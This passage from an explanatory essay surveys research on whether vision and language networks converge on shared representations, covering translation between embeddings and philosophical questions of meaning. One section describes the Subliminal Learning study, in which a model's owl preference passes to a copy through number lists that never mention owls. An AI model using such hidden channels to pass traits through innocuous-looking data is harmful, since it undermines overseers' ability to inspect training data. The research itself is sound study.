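The overlap was still small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.135 for one pair of models with this method, which means the models agreed on about 1.4 of every ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.1 of every ten.

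In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that model size distorts many measures of similarity. Measures that compare the whole pattern of distances give even unrelated sets of activations a positive score, which rises with the number of units in a layer. Depth also matters, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Deeper models have more pairs, so their best match is higher by chance alone.

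To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and recalculate the best match many times. This gives a threshold τ that unrelated data would rarely exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (maximum score − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.30, where the maximum is 1. The corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.21, so the apparent gain from size disappears.

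Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between a standard global measure and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more able, the pairs had more neighbours in common, but the distances between those neighbours did not become more similar. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks are converging only on local neighbourhoods.

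Shi and colleagues dispute part of this conclusion. The threshold depends mainly on the pair of layers that scores highest by chance, and in some families of models this chance score rises faster than the real one. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, using the original method of preparing the activations, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

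Neither side's trends are very reliable. In another family, BLOOMZ, preparing the activations differently changed the trend in global similarity from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in shared neighbours from 0.84 to −0.92. Two of the four families had only three model sizes, too few for a statistically significant trend.

### Fine and coarse agreement

What counts as "local" also depends on the size of the collection. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may just be other vehicles. Among millions, a vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they searched 15 million items, but stayed steady if they also increased the number of neighbours to 1 per cent of the collection. They conclude that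 vision and language models share broad categories but arrange items differently within them.

Shi and colleagues agree that a larger collection tests finer distinctions, and they measured how quickly the overlap fell for different pairs of models. At the typical rates they found, if the collection grows 64-fold and the number of neighbours stays the same, a vision model and a language model keep 9 per cent of their original overlap. Two vision models keep about 42 per cent, and two language models with the same design but different random starting weights keep about 96 per cent.

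Networks can converge to different degrees. Those that differ only in their random starting weights can share even fine distinctions. In a network trained on text instead of pictures, "dog" is still close to other animals, but its breeds, poses and habits may be arranged differently.

### Moving a state from one network to another

If two networks arrange concepts similarly, it should be possible to translate between their codes. *Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) models communication between two minds as such a translation, in which a concept survives only if the translation doesn't turn it into zero. For example, a translation that kept the first unit of network 1 and ignored the second would still distinguish dogs from kettles, but it would give dogs and wolves the same value, 3. The paper shows how a concept can be lost between two systems that each represent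 it well, though this is a mathematical model rather than a finding about real minds.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned to translate between models that turn a text into a single vector, called an embedding, without any examples of the same text embedded by both models. They trained the translator so that its output looked like the other model's embeddings, similar texts kept similar vectors, and translating there and back returned the original vector. For the best pairs of models, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, and the method matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their counterparts without a mistake.

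This is strong evidence that some text models share more than broad categories, since the translator used only the shape of each space. But all the models had learned from human text. Koepke and colleagues caution that similar successes come from restricted settings and may not extend to realistic collections of pictures and text.

A successful translation still doesn't show that the second network can use what it receives. Cárdenas Piepereit tested this with small language models, training a translator to convert one model's activations for a question into another's. For three pairs of models, the translated activations for 20 new questions were closest to the correct ones 45 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance. With FLAN-T5, which has a different design, the translator did no better than chance.

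Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated activations into the second model while it completed the prompt "Answer:". For one pair of models, the text it produced was closest to the original question in 7 of 30 trials, and in none when the activations came from a different question. The method never worked for the other two pairs, although their translations were just as accurate.

Even the successful trials gave odd results. Given the activations for a question about the square of 9, the second model wrote about the area of a triangle. Given those for a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle, it wrote about how many legs animals have. The transfer may have preserved something about the topic or form of the question, but not the question itself. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the experiment transferred a vehicle rather than a meaning. Even that conclusion needs more evidence,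 because only seven trials succeeded.

### A love of owls in lists of numbers

Some information passes between networks only if they have a common origin. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on these lists. The lists never mentioned owls, but after training, the copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from about 12 per cent. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models started from different weights.

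Suppose a network has one adjustable weight, *u*, that affects two outputs: 2*u* for numbers and 3*u* for owl preference. At first *u* is 1, so the outputs are 2 and 3. Training the network to increase its owl preference raises *u* to 1.2, which also raises the number output to 2.4. If a copy of the original network is trained to produce 2.4 as its number output, its *u* also rises to 1.2, which raises its owl preference to 3.6.

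Another network could have the same initial outputs but a number output of 4 − 2*v* and an owl output of 3*v*, with *v* starting at 1. To produce the number 2.4, it has to lower *v* to 0.8, which reduces its owl output from 3 to 2.4. Training on the same number has the opposite effect on the owl output because this network connects the two outputs differently. Cloud and colleagues prove more generally that if two networks start with the same weights, a small enough step towards making one imitate the other's outputs, on any data, will not move it further from the other overall.

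The copy already had whatever concept of owls the original had, so the lists changed what it did with that concept rather than teaching it what an owl is. They did this through a code that only networks with closely related weights could pick up. Subliminal learning relies on details that separately trained models mostly don't share, unlike translation between embeddings, which uses structure those models have in common.

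### Whether shared structure fixes shared meaning

The same structure doesn't guarantee the same meaning. As with the words "left" and "right", we could swap the dog with the kettle and the wolf with the teapot in the table of four items without changing any of the distances, so the distances alone don't determine which point is the dog. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem because they know which input produced each point.

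The results of Jha and colleagues suggest that large collections of real texts have few such symmetries, so there may be only one good way to match two models. But matching two models to each other does not match either of them to the world. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. People there would write about it as we write about water. A network trained on their text could have the same structure as one trained on ours, but if the two networks' states refer to liquids at all, they would refer to different ones.

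Landau and Keren argue that similarity between two real networks cannot solve the disjunction problem, because both might respond to horses on dark nights as they do to dogs. Their agreement would not show whether that response is a mistake. Landau and Keren think the evidence for convergence is compatible with the modest claim that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures. To learn what those structures represent, they recommend studying what each model uses them for.

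Fodor and Lepore object to views like Churchland's, on which a concept's content depends on its position in a space. They argue that it would be circular to explain what the dimensions of the space mean by positions in that same space. But if a dimension means "red" because red things cause activity along it, then the concept of a dog could mean "dog" because dogs cause it, and its position would not be needed to explain its meaning.

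Shared structure can still be good evidence of shared meaning. If two networks learned about the same world for similar purposes, and both place dogs near wolves and use that placement to predict barking, it would be surprising if one of them represented something other than dogs. When one network learned from pictures and the other from text, the evidence is better for "dog" than for "spaniel", because such networks agree mainly on broad categories.

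Theories of meaning also disagree about what damage does to a concept. If rounding moves a network's state for dogs slightly towards its state for wolves, the state still means "dog" on the teleosemantic view. On conceptual-role theories, enough changes of this kind would turn it into a different concept.
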